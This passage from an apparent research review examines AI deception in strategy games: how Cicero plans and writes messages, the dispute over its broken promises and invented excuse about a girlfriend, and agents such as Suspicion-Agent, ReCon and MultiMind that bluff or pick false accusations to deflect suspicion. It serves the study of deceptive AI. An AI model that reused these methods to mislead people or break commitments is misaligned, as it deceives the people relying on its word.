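Next, Cicero chooses an intent for the message, which consists of orders for itself and orders for its partner. Its own orders are the ones it currently plans to submit. For its partner, it considers orders that the partner is fairly likely to follow and that a human might plausibly propose, and picks the ones that are best for Cicero. A second language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, then writes several candidate messages based on the intent, the board and the conversation.

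Finally, Cicero filters the candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and together they rejected about half of the messages in its league games. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, since these probably contradict the plan. A third estimates how each message would affect the recipient's moves. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and submits the latest version at the end of the turn.

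### Teaching a language model to write about a plan

To train the message writer, Bakhtin and colleagues needed human messages paired with the plans they expressed. They had almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games, but no record of what the players were planning when they wrote them. The orders players eventually submitted were an unreliable guide, since a player might have lied in a message or changed plans after sending it.

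They solved this with a separate labelling model, which they trained to predict orders from conversations in which the players seemed to have told the truth. To find these conversations, they estimated how likely someone was to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and discarded the 5% of turns where this was most likely.

To label a message, they gave this model the conversation up to that point and added invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders. They used the model's prediction as the message's intent. On 194 messages the researchers had labelled by hand, the predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version of the model. Restricting the training data to truthful turns accounted for the last four percentage points of that improvement.

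Cicero's developers excluded deceptive data when training the labelling model, but the model that writes Cicero's messages learned from the full set of conversations, including the lies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) is therefore only partly right to report that the developers excluded deceptive training data. If a human player promised support and then attacked, the label would normally be the promised support. The message writer thus learned to express whatever plan it receives. Cicero's honesty depends on the message writer receiving the real plan, and an operator who supplied a false one would probably get a convincing lie.

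### Allowing for betrayal without detecting lies

The planning method is called piKL, after π, the usual symbol for a policy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It assumes that players want a high score but also tend to do what people normally do after such a conversation. Each player maximises the expected score minus a penalty, which is *λ* times the divergence from the anchor policy. The resulting policy is

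π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

Here τ(*a*) is the probability of the orders *a* under the anchor policy, and *Q*(*a*) is the player's expected score from them, given the current predictions for everyone else. As *λ* decreases, the prediction moves from the anchor policy towards the orders with the highest expected score.

Suppose that an English player has promised not to attack. The anchor policy gives "keep promise" a probability of 0.9 and "attack" a probability of 0.1, but keeping the promise is worth 0.5 and attacking is worth 0.6. The odds of an attack are then

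(0.1/0.9) × exp((0.6 − 0.5)/*λ*)

If *λ* is 0.1, the odds are about 0.30 to 1, so the player attacks about 23% of the time. If *λ* is 0.02, the odds are about 16.5 to 1, so the player attacks about 94% of the time. The promise and the board are the same in both cases, and only how strongly the player is assumed to stick to normal human behaviour differs.

This calculation holds *Q* fixed, but in practice *Q* changes. If England becomes more likely to attack, France's best orders change, and so does the value of England's attack. Cicero therefore repeats the calculation 256 times for each of the other players and averages the results.

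The *λ* that fits a given person is unknown, so Cicero samples from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest thinking of these values as types of player, from ruthless to conventional. In the example, averaging over the six values gives about a 69% chance of an attack. If the attack gained only 0.01, the chance would be about 39%. Cicero also scales *λ* up or down depending on how uncertain the position is, so its actual predictions would differ somewhat.

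Cicero accounts for the possibility that a player is lying without classifying any message as a lie. A promise to cooperate raises the predicted probability of cooperation through the anchor policy, while a larger gain from betrayal lowers it through *Q*. Cicero makes the same prediction for two players with the same position, history and messages, even if only one of them is sincere.

Cicero uses a similar formula to choose its own orders, picking the set with the highest value of *Q*(*a*) + *λ* log τ(*a*), with *λ* fixed at 0.003. In the example, the 9-to-1 odds in favour of keeping the promise add only 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.0066, to its value. Cicero would therefore break the promise for any gain above that, which is less than 5% of the average player's score of about 0.143 (one seventh of the 1 point a whole game is worth). Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately set *λ* lower here than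 when predicting other people, so that Cicero could depart from what a human would do when the human choice looked like a mistake.

### How close Cicero comes to modelling beliefs

Negotiations in Diplomacy are private, so a good prediction must account for what each player has heard. If Cicero, playing Italy, agrees with Austria to move to Venice, it should not predict that France will react to the plan, because France does not know about it. Cicero therefore makes a separate prediction for each player, based only on the board, the recent moves and that player's conversation with Cicero. It then combines the predictions, using patterns learned from human games to allow for deals the other players may have made with each other.

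These pairwise predictions also include what the other player might expect from Cicero. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes this as predicting "what other players think the agent's policy will be". This amounts to a second-order belief about only one thing, the orders for the current turn. Cicero can represent attitudes such as England's trust in France, or Russia's mistaken belief that Austria is its ally, only by how they would affect orders.

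This method can miss a leaked secret. If Austria tells France about the plan for Venice, Cicero cannot see that conversation and predicts France's orders as if France had heard nothing from Austria. It allows for possible coordination between players, but has no variable for whether France knows the plan. If France then complains to Cicero, the complaint becomes part of their conversation and can change the prediction. A human player might have suspected the leak earlier, for instance because Austria had a reason to talk.

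The filter that estimates a message's effect is closer to how people choose their words carefully. For each candidate message, Cicero predicts the orders the recipient would give after reading it, then estimates how well its own planned orders would do against them. If Cicero plans to attack Edinburgh, a message that mentions the attack scores badly because England would defend. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where players shouldn't announce that they are about to play rock.

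Cicero's developers wanted the filter to prevent blunders, not to find the most persuasive message. The filter compares eight candidate messages and acts only if their scores differ enough, which the developers expected to happen about 15% of the time. It then removes the three with the lowest scores and picks one of the others at random. When Diplomacy experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the accepted ones 62% of the time.

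Cicero's design leaves out two things that human negotiators care about. Cicero considers a message's effect only on the current turn, so it doesn't estimate how a broken promise will affect a relationship five turns later. It also has no control over tone. Bakhtin and colleagues decided against adding tone to the intents because richer intents would have been harder to label and plan, and might have pushed the language model beyond what it had learned. They did shape the style of Cicero's opening messages by showing the model friendly examples written by experts.

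Meta AI claimed in its announcement that other players will not work with an agent unless it shows empathy and builds relationships. Cicero can produce sympathetic sentences because people wrote such sentences in the games it was trained on. But it does not estimate whether its partner is angry or afraid, and its planner never selects a sympathetic tone.

### Forty games against people

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. The players did not know that one of them was a program, and the one player who voiced a suspicion did so only afterwards.

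These results show that a program can play full Diplomacy very well without modelling emotions or long-term relationships, but not how much its messages helped. To gauge this, the researchers compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given before any talk that turn. Its final orders led to 2.6 successfully coordinated support moves per game, up from about 2.1. Talking therefore helped Cicero to cooperate, but it still cooperated less than the human players in the same games, who managed about 3.5.

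In simulated games against six programs that imitated human players, the number of messages mattered more than their content. Cicero scored 32.0% and a version that sent no messages scored 13.7%, but a version with no intents or filters scored 35.5%, and one that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. The imitators had learned from human games that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so Cicero's lead over the silent version is not strong evidence that its negotiation worked. Against six copies of Cicero, the version that sent more messages scored only 15.7%, little more than the 14.3% expected from an equal player.

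### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said it was "designed to never intentionally backstab", because its messages match its plans at the time, though those plans sometimes change. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues reject this description. They read the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero engages in premeditated deception, breaks deals and tells outright lies.

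Both sides agree that Cicero makes promises and then breaks them. This can happen even if every promise is sincere, because Cicero can change its plan after making a promise. Suppose that Cicero, playing France, plans to leave England alone and says so. Germany then offers to support a French attack on England. Cicero recalculates, finds that the attack has become more valuable, and switches plans as soon as the gain exceeds the small bonus for consistency. Cicero is not required to warn England. The model that decides when to send messages does not take the plan into account, and the filter would probably remove a warning anyway, since a warned opponent would defend.

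This explanation fits one of Park and colleagues' examples well. Cicero, playing France, agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Its plan could have changed between the two conversations, even without a new offer from Germany, because Cicero recalculates after every message.

The description of Cicero as "changing its mind" fits another example less well. Cicero, playing as Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and later attacked. Such an agreement covers several turns, but Cicero plans only the current one. For later turns, it fills in the intent with moves that a human would be likely to discuss. A promise about next year may therefore have no plan behind it, so breaking it may not be a change of mind.

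When Russia asked why Cicero had attacked, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. That might be true, since the planner does predict betrayals. But the language model receives only the planned orders, not the reasons for them. It was probably imitating what people write after attacking an ally, so its answer is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked.

Park and colleagues' main example is harder to explain. Cicero, again playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this cannot be a change of mind, because Cicero approached England only after planning the attack with Germany.

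They are right that a single change of plan does not explain this sequence, but other features of the system might. The promise was conditional ("if anyone invades"), and an intent consists of orders, which cannot express a condition. To keep up with fast games, the researchers also used a separate machine for each conversation, and each machine restarted its work only when its partner sent a message, so messages to England could lag behind what Cicero had agreed with Germany. Finally, the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, an estimate based on just 20 such messages.

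The transcript does not show which of these possibilities is right, but a record of Cicero's intents could. If its planned orders already included the invasion when it reassured England, the message did not match the plan, and Lewis's description is wrong in this case. Even then, premeditation in the ordinary sense would require Cicero to have chosen the message because it would mislead England. The only part of the system that does something similar is the filter, which, once an attack is planned, favours messages that leave the victim badly placed to respond.

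In Park and colleagues' last example, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the language model often invented details about its personal life, because players in the training games chatted about theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The reply was false and may have made Cicero seem more human, but the planner wasn't involved. The researchers themselves decided to conceal that Cicero was a program.

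*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a LessWrong post, quotes the writer Gwern as arguing that honesty is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. Each of Cicero's messages might match its current plan while the system as a whole makes promises, benefits from the trust they create and breaks them. This describes the demilitarised zone well, and it explains why the two sides address different questions. Lewis was describing how Cicero produces a message, while Park and colleagues were describing what happens to the people who rely on it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also classifies Cicero by its effect on others, and so considers it clearly deceptive despite its honest design.

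The same post quotes another developer, Adam Lerer, on why the team gave up on deliberate deception. Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", he wrote, and so could not judge how much a lie would damage later cooperation. This counts against the view that predicting actions is enough. Cicero predicted actions well enough to win games but, by Lerer's account, not well enough to judge when to lie. For that, it would have needed some model of how trust changes over time.

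Cicero sometimes benefited from betrayal anyway. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), its partners would often excuse an opportunistic move as an understandable mistake and keep working with it, which left Cicero in a much better position. This worked less well when Cicero repeated it with the same player. The partners came up with the excuse themselves, and Cicero did not need to predict that they would.

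### Does Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero's communication more directly. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people, and Cicero played the remaining countries. The human players knew some of their opponents were programs. Before each round of negotiation, they entered their planned orders. During the round, they marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

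Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good, but it was still clearly the stronger player. With Austria, for example, it finished with 7.9 supply centres on average, compared with 1.0 for people.

The researchers could not directly measure how often Cicero lied, since only people could label their own messages, so they looked for broken commitments. A program extracted the moves that players promised in their messages and compared them with the orders they submitted. To detect persuasion, it searched for cases where a player adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

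| | Cicero | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the sender marked as lies | not measured | 318 of 7,395 (4.3%) |
| Messages that human recipients thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Commitments broken to humans, per message | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Commitments broken to Cicero, per message | 0.57% | 1.2% |
| Successful attempts to persuade humans | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Successful attempts to persuade Cicero | 7.0% | 8.6% |

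People thought that Cicero lied twice as often as other humans did, even though it broke fewer commitments per message. Their suspicions were generally unreliable, and they correctly identified only five of the 45 lies in the 2,276 messages they sent each other. Cicero received 273 of the 318 lies people told. People sent it more messages, but they also lied to it at a higher rate, in about 5% of their messages to Cicero compared with 2% of their messages to one another.

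The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed nearly a third of the real ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues also counted a change of plan as a broken commitment if the player didn't announce it, so the figures are weak evidence of what players intended.

The comparison also depends on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per seat. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, which makes Cicero's rate per message look low. Per seat, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments in a game and people broke about 1.4. The evidence therefore supports neither the claim that Cicero was much more reliable than the people it played nor Park and colleagues' description of it as an expert liar.

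The difference in persuasion is larger, and the program that detected persuasion was more accurate. About four in five of the cases it flagged were real. People made suggestions about as often as Cicero, in roughly 8% of messages, but were nearly twice as successful at persuading other people. Distrust of machines may explain part of this, since the players knew that Cicero was in the game and could identify it fairly well by the end. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, gave a simpler explanation in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He said that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make", but that it struggles to be convincing and hardly reacts to what others tell it.

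The same researchers also had Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could exchange messages and the other four were silent. In some games the three could write normally, in others they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Messages about moves worked best, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages. Playing France instead of Russia, a country of middling strength, added 2.8.

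The estimate of 0.2 has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, so meaningful messages may have had no effect or a moderate one. The experiment also measures what Cicero gains from talking to copies of itself, which are hard to persuade, and people might respond more to a well-written proposal. Still, the experiment and the human games together suggest that Cicero wins mostly through tactics. Its victories are good evidence that a program can win at Diplomacy by predicting actions, but much weaker evidence that it can deceive people well this way.

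### Spotting an offer that is too good to be true

Cicero's ability to evaluate moves is useful for detecting other players' deception. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to calculate three quantities for proposals in which one player asks another to make a move and promises something in return.

- **Bait** is how much the victim would gain by accepting the proposal if the other player kept the promise.
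- **Switch** is how much worse off the victim would be if they accepted and the other player broke it.
- **Edge** is how much the deceiver would gain if the victim accepted instead of following their original plan.

Suppose Italy asks France to move an army out of Burgundy and promises to attack Germany in return. If Italy attacks, France expects a score of 0.25 if it moves and 0.20 if it stays, so the bait is 0.05. If France moves and Italy does something else, France expects 0.12 instead of 0.25, so the switch is 0.13. If Italy secretly plans that other move and expects 0.22 when France leaves Burgundy but 0.18 when it stays, the edge is 0.04. The offer is suspicious because all three values are positive. Calculating them doesn't require an estimate of what Italy or France believes.

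The researchers gave these three numbers, along with the text of the message, to a small neural network. They tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. When the network flagged a message as a lie, it was right 95% of the time, whereas a general-purpose language model flagged almost half of the messages. However, the network missed many of the lies.

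Any method that works with moves would probably have missed some of these lies. In the full collection of 17,289 messages, players had marked 842 as lies, and only 286 of these were about moves. The others included feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information. A player may tell such a lie to keep the other person's trust for later, rather than to change their orders this turn, and Cicero has no way to represent that aim.

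## The view that deception rests on reasoning about beliefs

Some researchers think a good deceiver must model beliefs, because lies such as feigned loyalty work by changing what the victim believes. A player who models what each listener believes can choose which lie to tell, to whom and when.

Suppose a werewolf wants to pass herself off as the seer, a villager who can secretly check another player's role at night. The claim may convince most of the village, but the real seer will know it is false. If the werewolf suspects that Anna is the seer, she should wait until Anna is out of the game before making the claim. If Anna has already hinted at her role to Ben, he may still doubt the claim after Anna is gone. The werewolf can work this out from who knows what, even if she has never faced this situation before. A player who relied on records of past behaviour would need similar examples.

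Research on children gives this view some support. According to *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, earlier studies found that understanding false beliefs predicted whether preschoolers lied, while understanding beliefs about beliefs predicted whether they avoided giving the lie away afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, studied 109 children aged three to five and linked false-belief understanding to lying to help someone else. But Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times over about eight months and found that false-belief understanding did not predict how their lying developed, whereas self-control and understanding what other people want and have had a chance to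 find out did. Young liars may therefore need to keep track of who has seen what before they need the idea of a false belief.

### Hide-and-seek, one order at a time

A two-action game of hide-and-seek shows how a program can represent beliefs about beliefs. The seeker tries to match the hider's choice. Suppose the hider has gone left in 7 of the last 10 rounds. Each player in the table assumes that the opponent reasons one order lower than it does.

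| Player | What the player expects | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker of order 0 | The hider usually goes left | Left |
| Hider of order 1 | The seeker has counted and will look left | Right |
| Seeker of order 2 | The hider expects me on the left and will go right | Right |
| Hider of order 3 | The seeker expects me on the right and will look there | Left |
| Seeker of order 4 | The hider expects me on the right and will go left | Left |

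Researchers call a player of order *k* a *k*-ToM agent, after theory of mind. *Reading wild minds* used such programs as opponents for seven species of primates. Its order-zero program tracks how often the opponent chooses each side and assumes that abrupt changes are unlikely.

The hider of order one represents what the seeker has seen, which can differ from the full record of play. Suppose that the seeker leaves for five rounds, and the hider goes right in all of them against somebody else. The record now shows 7 lefts and 8 rights, but the seeker has still seen only 7 lefts and 3 rights. A hider who works from the full record will expect the seeker to look on the right, hide on the left and get caught. One who tracks what the seeker has seen will hide on the right and escape, using the same kind of reasoning that the false-belief task tests.

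Deeper reasoning is not always better. The hider of order three goes left, where even an order-zero seeker will find him. The seeker of order four makes the same choice as the seeker of order zero, so one move is not enough to tell how deeply a player has reasoned. A player has to judge the opponent's order correctly, which takes many rounds. *Theory of Mind* points out that a player has no reason to go beyond order zero if the other player's actions cannot affect his situation.

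In *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, 48 adults played games of 60 rounds against programs of orders zero, one and two, all designed to deceive them. The order-zero program used only a count of the player's past choices to pick a hiding place where the player was unlikely to look. A program can therefore escape a seeker repeatedly without representing the seeker's beliefs.

### Planting a false pattern

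So far, the hider has only exploited an expectation the seeker already had, but a hider can also create one. Suppose the hider has gone left and right equally often, and the seeker looks on whichever side the hider has chosen more often, choosing at random when the counts are equal. The hider goes left *n* times to establish a habit and then right *n* times.

The first round breaks even on average because the seeker is guessing. The hider then loses the other *n* − 1 rounds on the left, since the seeker now looks there. After the switch, the seeker keeps looking left because the lefts still outnumber the rights at the start of each round, so the hider wins all *n* rounds on the right. The total is *n* − (*n* − 1), or 1 point, however long the pattern was. When all rounds are worth the same, a longer deception therefore earns fewer points per round. A hider who switches after a single round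 earns 1 point every two rounds, while one who plants five lefts earns 1 point every ten.

Planting becomes worthwhile when the later rounds are worth more. Suppose the first four rounds are worth 1 point each and the next four are worth *s* points each. A hider who plants lefts in the first four loses 3 points on average and then wins 4*s*. A hider who switches sides every round scores 2 points in the first half and 2*s* in the second. Planting is better if 4*s* − 3 > 2*s* + 2, or *s* > 2.5. With *s* = 4, planting scores 13 points and switching scores 10. Planting can also be worthwhile against a seeker who forms expectations quickly but gives them up slowly.

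Losing the planting rounds gives the hider some reason to think the seeker has been misled by the planted pattern. An order-two seeker would expect a reversal and look right from the start, so the hider would win those rounds and lose after the switch. No plan works against a seeker who chooses each side at random with equal probability, because every choice then earns zero on average. As in poker, a player can gain from modelling an opponent only if the opponent is predictable.

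A program could also learn to plant patterns by trial and error, without modeling beliefs, if it played enough games in which the stakes rose halfway through. But a hider that models beliefs can work out the plan before the first round.

### From watching agents to deceiving them

Researchers wrote the equations that give *k*-ToM programs beliefs about beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) instead tried to learn a model of other agents from data, by training a neural network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of simulated agents it observed. The network's weights captured what the agents had in common, and a short numerical summary, called an embedding, captured what was distinctive about a particular agent. One of ToMnet's three modules processes an agent's past episodes to find its general tendencies, according to *ToMCAT* (2025), which reuses the design to help programs work in teams.

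The researchers trained ToMnet on agents that could not see their whole environment. They found that it implicitly learned that these agents could have false beliefs, and that they could also train it to predict the beliefs explicitly. However, ToMnet only observed the agents and did not try to mislead them. A later replication, published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), also predicted agents' movements accurately. But about 10% of the training data were false-belief scenarios, and its researchers concluded that the network had mostly learned to recognise patterns in the data. Premack and Woodruff had faced the same doubt about the chimpanzee Sarah.

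A model of deception needs an aim as well as a prediction. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version of the strict definition, in which the deceiver must intend the target to hold a false belief. The deceiver therefore has to model the target's beliefs, and *AVCORP* places it one order of theory of mind above the target.

They build on the work of the computer scientist Ștefan Sarkadi, whose formal models of deception also give the deceiver a theory of the target's mind. In 2023 Sarkadi described an escalation in which an investigator has to model how the deceiver models the investigator, and the deceiver then has to reason one order higher. In his simulation, deception favoured agents with higher-order theory of mind.

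The hide-and-seek table shows why such an escalation can start, since each player beats an opponent who reasons exactly one order lower. It could stop if players randomise, or if the extra reasoning takes more effort than it is worth. Saad and colleagues note that, according to behavioural models, people mostly reason at the first or second order. A simulation can show that deception can reward deeper reasoning under particular payoffs, but this doesn't establish that poker or Werewolf has those payoffs.

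### Suspicion-Agent: beliefs in a poker prompt

Language models let researchers add beliefs to a program by asking for them in ordinary sentences. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Suspicion-Agent*, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now more than three years old. They tested it mainly on Leduc hold'em, the six-card game described earlier. For each decision, prompts take the model through four steps.

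1. It turns the numerical state of the game into readable text.
2. It reviews earlier games against the same opponent and describes how that opponent plays with different cards.
3. It uses this description and the current betting to estimate the probability of each card that the opponent may hold.
4. It proposes several plans, predicts the opponent's response to each, estimates the chances of winning and chooses an action.

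This is the first-order version, which infers the opponent's cards. In the second step of the second-order version, the model must also take the position of an opponent who can see the model's actions but not its card, and describe what that opponent would conclude about its style of play. The model must also say when its actions are likely to influence the opponent.

Guo and colleagues compared the versions over 100 games against DMC, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself. GPT-4 lost 72 chips without modelling its opponent and 26 with the first-order version. The second-order agent won 24 chips and raised most often. When DMC checked, which suggested that its card did not match the shared one, the agent would raise with a weak hand to make DMC fold.

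A single game can win or lose up to 14 chips, so luck could explain part of the improvement. If a typical game changed the score by 4 chips, totals over 100 games would vary by about 40 chips by chance, and the difference between two totals by about 57. On that assumption, the 50-chip gap between the first- and second-order versions could easily be luck, while the 96-chip gap between no modelling and the second-order version is harder to attribute to luck. The bluffs do not prove that the agent reasoned about beliefs either, because it could have chosen them from a simple record that DMC often folds after checking. The agent had unusually good records, since it saw the opponent's card after every game.

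The full agent beat three learning programs and lost 22 chips to a program that approximated an equilibrium. The same design lost overall when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, so the prompts helped only the more capable model.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the poker agent SAGE, repeated the comparison in 2026 with a plain language-model agent. Each agent played 60 games against each of six styles of opponent in Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. In Liar's Dice, players make rising claims about hidden dice and challenge claims they doubt. In Goofspiel, they simultaneously bid numbered cards for prizes.

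| Game | Plain agent, points per game | Suspicion-Agent, points per game | Text processed, compared with plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 0.778 | 0.717 | 14 times as much |
| Liar's Dice | 0.217 | 0.222 | 38 times as much |
| Goofspiel | 1.444 | 2.247 | 30 times as much |

Suspicion-Agent did clearly better only in Goofspiel. Both players start that game with the same known cards, so they have no hidden hand to lie about, and the main task is to predict bids. The results from the two games with hidden cards or dice offer little support for the idea that reasoning about beliefs improves bluffing. Chen and colleagues also found that when language-model agents reason freely, their probability estimates for an opponent's next move can range from 10% to 90% in the same situation, which would make them a poor guide to choosing a bluff.

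### Recursive contemplation in Avalon

Beliefs matter more in Avalon than in Leduc, because players talk and Merlin's side loses if the evil players identify him. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, noticed that language models playing Merlin sometimes objected to a team by saying they were Merlin and knew it included an evil player. To prevent such mistakes, they developed a two-stage procedure called recursive contemplation, or ReCon.

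In the formulation stage, the model infers everyone's role from the game so far, then drafts private thoughts about the situation and a statement. In the refinement stage, it predicts how players in each of the other roles, good and evil, would interpret the statement. It then revises its thoughts and the statement, and the other players see only the revised statement. The inferences about roles are first-order beliefs, and the predictions about interpretations are second-order beliefs. A model playing Merlin that was about to reveal its role should predict at this stage that the evil side would learn who Merlin was.

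Wang and colleagues tested ReCon with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and with Claude 2, all of which are now old models. They compared it with a model that reasoned step by step before speaking but lacked ReCon's two extra stages. ReCon had the highest success rate on the good side with both ChatGPT and Claude, and on the evil side with ChatGPT. Removing either stage, or the questions about other players' perspectives, lowered the success rate.

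The detailed results are less favourable to the belief view. The questions about perspective made a notable difference for the good side, but the refinement stage had the larger effect for the evil side, which has to do most of the deceiving. That stage prompts the model about beliefs but also lets it revise its statement, so part of the benefit may have come from revising alone. When both sides reasoned step by step, the good side won 15.0% of games and the evil side 85.0%. When both used ReCon, the good side won 19.4% and the evil side 70.6%. These last two figures do not add up to 100%, so they probably come from different sets of games, but they suggest that ReCon did not particularly help deceivers.

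Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare more than 2,300 statements from 20 games. ReCon's statements did better on all six measures, including how well they concealed private information. But when the model had only one of the two stages, adding the question about perspectives improved nearly every measure except concealment. Being able to think privately may be enough to keep a model from giving away its role, even if it doesn't consider what others believe.

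Newer models have used the procedure to detect deception. Saad and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play an investigator in a simplified Avalon without Merlin, reasoning either with ReCon or with another method, and a second model selected the better reasoning. The selected reasoning had identified both evil players by the end of 93.2% of games. However, language models wrote nearly all of the dialogue to fit assigned tactics, and the investigator never had to lie.

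### A Werewolf agent that searches for the safest statement

MultiMind, which plays a short form of Werewolf called One Night Ultimate Werewolf, is the clearest example of a program that chooses what to say by its effect on beliefs. After one night, the game's five players talk for three rounds and vote. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *MultiMind* that earlier agents mostly tried to infer roles and did not model whom the other players suspected.

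MultiMind first uses a language model to reduce each statement to a simple form such as "player 1 suspects player 3". A separate neural network with 25.4 million parameters takes the history of these statements, along with labels for facial expression and tone of voice, and produces a table *B*, where *B*[*j*, *i*] is the probability that player *j* assigns to player *i* being the werewolf. To train the network, the researchers had language models play thousands of games and asked every player after each statement whom they suspected. For games against people, they trained it further on recordings of human players.

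A planner then searches for up to three simple statements that MultiMind could make next. It runs each combination through the network and looks for the one that minimises

Σ *B*[*j*, *i*], summed over all players *j* other than *i*,

where *i* is MultiMind's own player. Suppose that the four other players currently assign it probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, a total of 0.85. If the network predicts that supporting player 1 would reduce the total to 0.75 and accusing player 2 would reduce it to 0.60, the planner chooses the accusation. A language model turns this into natural speech. The sum does not depend on whether player 2 is guilty, so the planner will select a false accusation whenever it lowers suspicion the most. In one game against a human seer, MultiMind was the werewolf and accused player 2, and the human voted for player 2.

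MultiMind, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as its language model, won 70.9% of its 86 appearances as the werewolf in games with a random mix of agents. An agent that reasoned directly from the conversation won 58.2% of 79, and the strongest rival won 67.1% of 82. MultiMind's lead over the strongest rival could easily be due to chance. Eight volunteers also played ten games each against mixed groups of agents. They voted against MultiMind in 19% of its appearances and against the other agents in 22% to 32%. This is encouraging for the design, but eight people is a very small sample.

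Zhang and colleagues replaced the belief network with Gemini, which had to estimate everyone's suspicions directly. With a search of 200 steps, the Gemini version won 53% of 100 games and the network version won 51%, but Gemini took over ten minutes to plan each statement while the network took about four seconds. Increasing the network's search to 500 steps raised its win rate to 66%. They did not test a version that kept the search but removed the beliefs, so the results show that searching through more statements helps when the planner has estimates of suspicion, but not how much the estimates contribute. A comparison with a planner that used the same search but shuffled suspicions would have been more informative.

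### Beliefs that somebody else supplied

All three agents reason about beliefs because their designers built them to. Suspicion-Agent and ReCon instruct the model to describe what other players think, and MultiMind has a network solely for estimating this. The main objection is that the agents' gains show only that such descriptions or estimates can help. They do not show that a language model would produce these by itself, much less that models that lie in Werewolf without special prompts track anyone's beliefs. Xie and colleagues found that even GPT-5.4 uses beliefs it is given better than beliefs it has to infer.

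Defenders of the belief view can accept this. They claim that a player needs to reason about beliefs to deceive well, whether that reasoning comes from training, a prompt or a separate network. If an agent lacks this reasoning, developers can make it more deceptive by adding it, as Zhang and colleagues did with a network that took less than five hours to train on one processor.

This reply works only if the gain comes from the content of the beliefs. The prompts in Suspicion-Agent and ReCon also make the model write more, review past play or revise a draft, and any of these could improve its decisions. If the beliefs are responsible, giving the agent false ones should make its deception worse in predictable ways. For example, a werewolf that wrongly thinks Ben trusts it should waste its lies on Ben.

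## The view that reading emotion gives a player an advantage

Sam Farha guessed that Moneymaker was bluffing but folded anyway, perhaps because he feared elimination. Nobody measured what Farha felt, but his fold illustrates why some people think reading emotion, or affect, gives a player an advantage.

The case for this view is strongest if it covers three mechanisms. Emotion can reveal private information, as when a player with a weak hand looks nervous. It can also change how people decide, so that someone who has just lost a large pot plays differently. And an opponent can provoke it on purpose. Each mechanism requires a different ability. A player needs to see or hear an opponent to notice nerves, but the results of recent hands may be enough to predict how someone plays after a loss. A player can even provoke anger without recognising it, by repeating whatever has worked before.

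### Reading a tell

In poker, a tell is an involuntary sign of how good a player's cards are. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Calling a Bluff*, Annie Duke, who gave up a career in psycholinguistics to play poker professionally, said in a radio interview that other players' faces helped her very little. Michael Slepian, a graduate student at Stanford University, suspected that observers were watching the wrong part of the body.

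He and his colleagues took 20 silent clips, averaging 1.6 seconds, of professionals placing bets at the 2009 World Series of Poker. Discover's *Forget poker faces, watch your opponent's arms if you want to win* (2013) quotes their description of the three versions of each clip. One showed the player from the table up, another the face and chest, and the last only the arms pushing chips forward. The viewers were 78 undergraduates, as The Economist's *A handy tip* also reports, and they rated the strength of each hand on a seven-point scale.

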